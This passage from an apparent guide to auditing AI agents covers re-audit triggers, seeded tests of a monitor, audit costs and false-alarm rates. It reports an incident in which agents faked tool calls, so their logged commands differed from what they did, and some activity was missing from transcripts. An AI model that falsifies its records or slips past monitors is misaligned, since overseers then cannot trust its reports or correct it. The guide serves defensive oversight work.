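| New model | Evaluations, seeded tests and the monitor's baseline |
| New harness | Loaded files, session counts, tool names in the monitor's rules, evaluations |
| New tool | Permissions, monitor rules, and a seeded test that uses the tool |
| New owner | Purpose and permissions, plus a test alert to the new person |
| New monitor or filter | All the seeded tests |
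| An incident or near miss | The whole audit for the affected agents and any that share their files or keys |

Spreading the 60 seeded tests over a quarter, at about five a week, would usually reveal within days that a monitor has stopped working. But if the shop changes the monitor halfway through, the 30 tests already run apply only to the old version and the count has to start again. If the new version then caught all of the remaining 30, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 9.5%.

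### What an audit costs

If reviewing each of the 44 agents in step 3 takes an hour and a half, each seeded test takes 15 minutes, and everything else takes 20 hours, the total is 66 + 15 + 20 = 101 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time every quarter. An investigation after an incident can cost far more. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the work at OpenAI's offices was planned for two days but took six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

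Reviewing false alarms may take more time than the audit. Dubey's judge flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. If the shop's agents run 5,000 sessions a day and 10 of those sessions have a real problem, a judge with the same error rates would raise about 260 false alarms and catch five or six of the problems. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 22 hours a day on reviews, and about one alert in 50 would be real. The shop could reserve the judge for sessions that move money and use cheaper checks elsewhere. It would then have to repeat the seeded tests, because fewer alarms may also mean fewer problems caught.

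Even a long audit can examine the wrong thing. The approved `AGENTS.md` may be correct, the signatures complete and the monitor's manual up to date while the agents run something else. Logs can also be wrong. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking tool calls, so the recorded commands and results differed from what the agents did.

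The auditor should therefore also work backwards from results. For the refund agents, this means choosing 20 payments at random from the payment provider's records and tracing each to an order, an approval, an agent session and an entry in the monitor's log. A payment with no matching session points to an agent or a key that the inventory doesn't list, and a session with no entry in the monitor's log is a gap in coverage.
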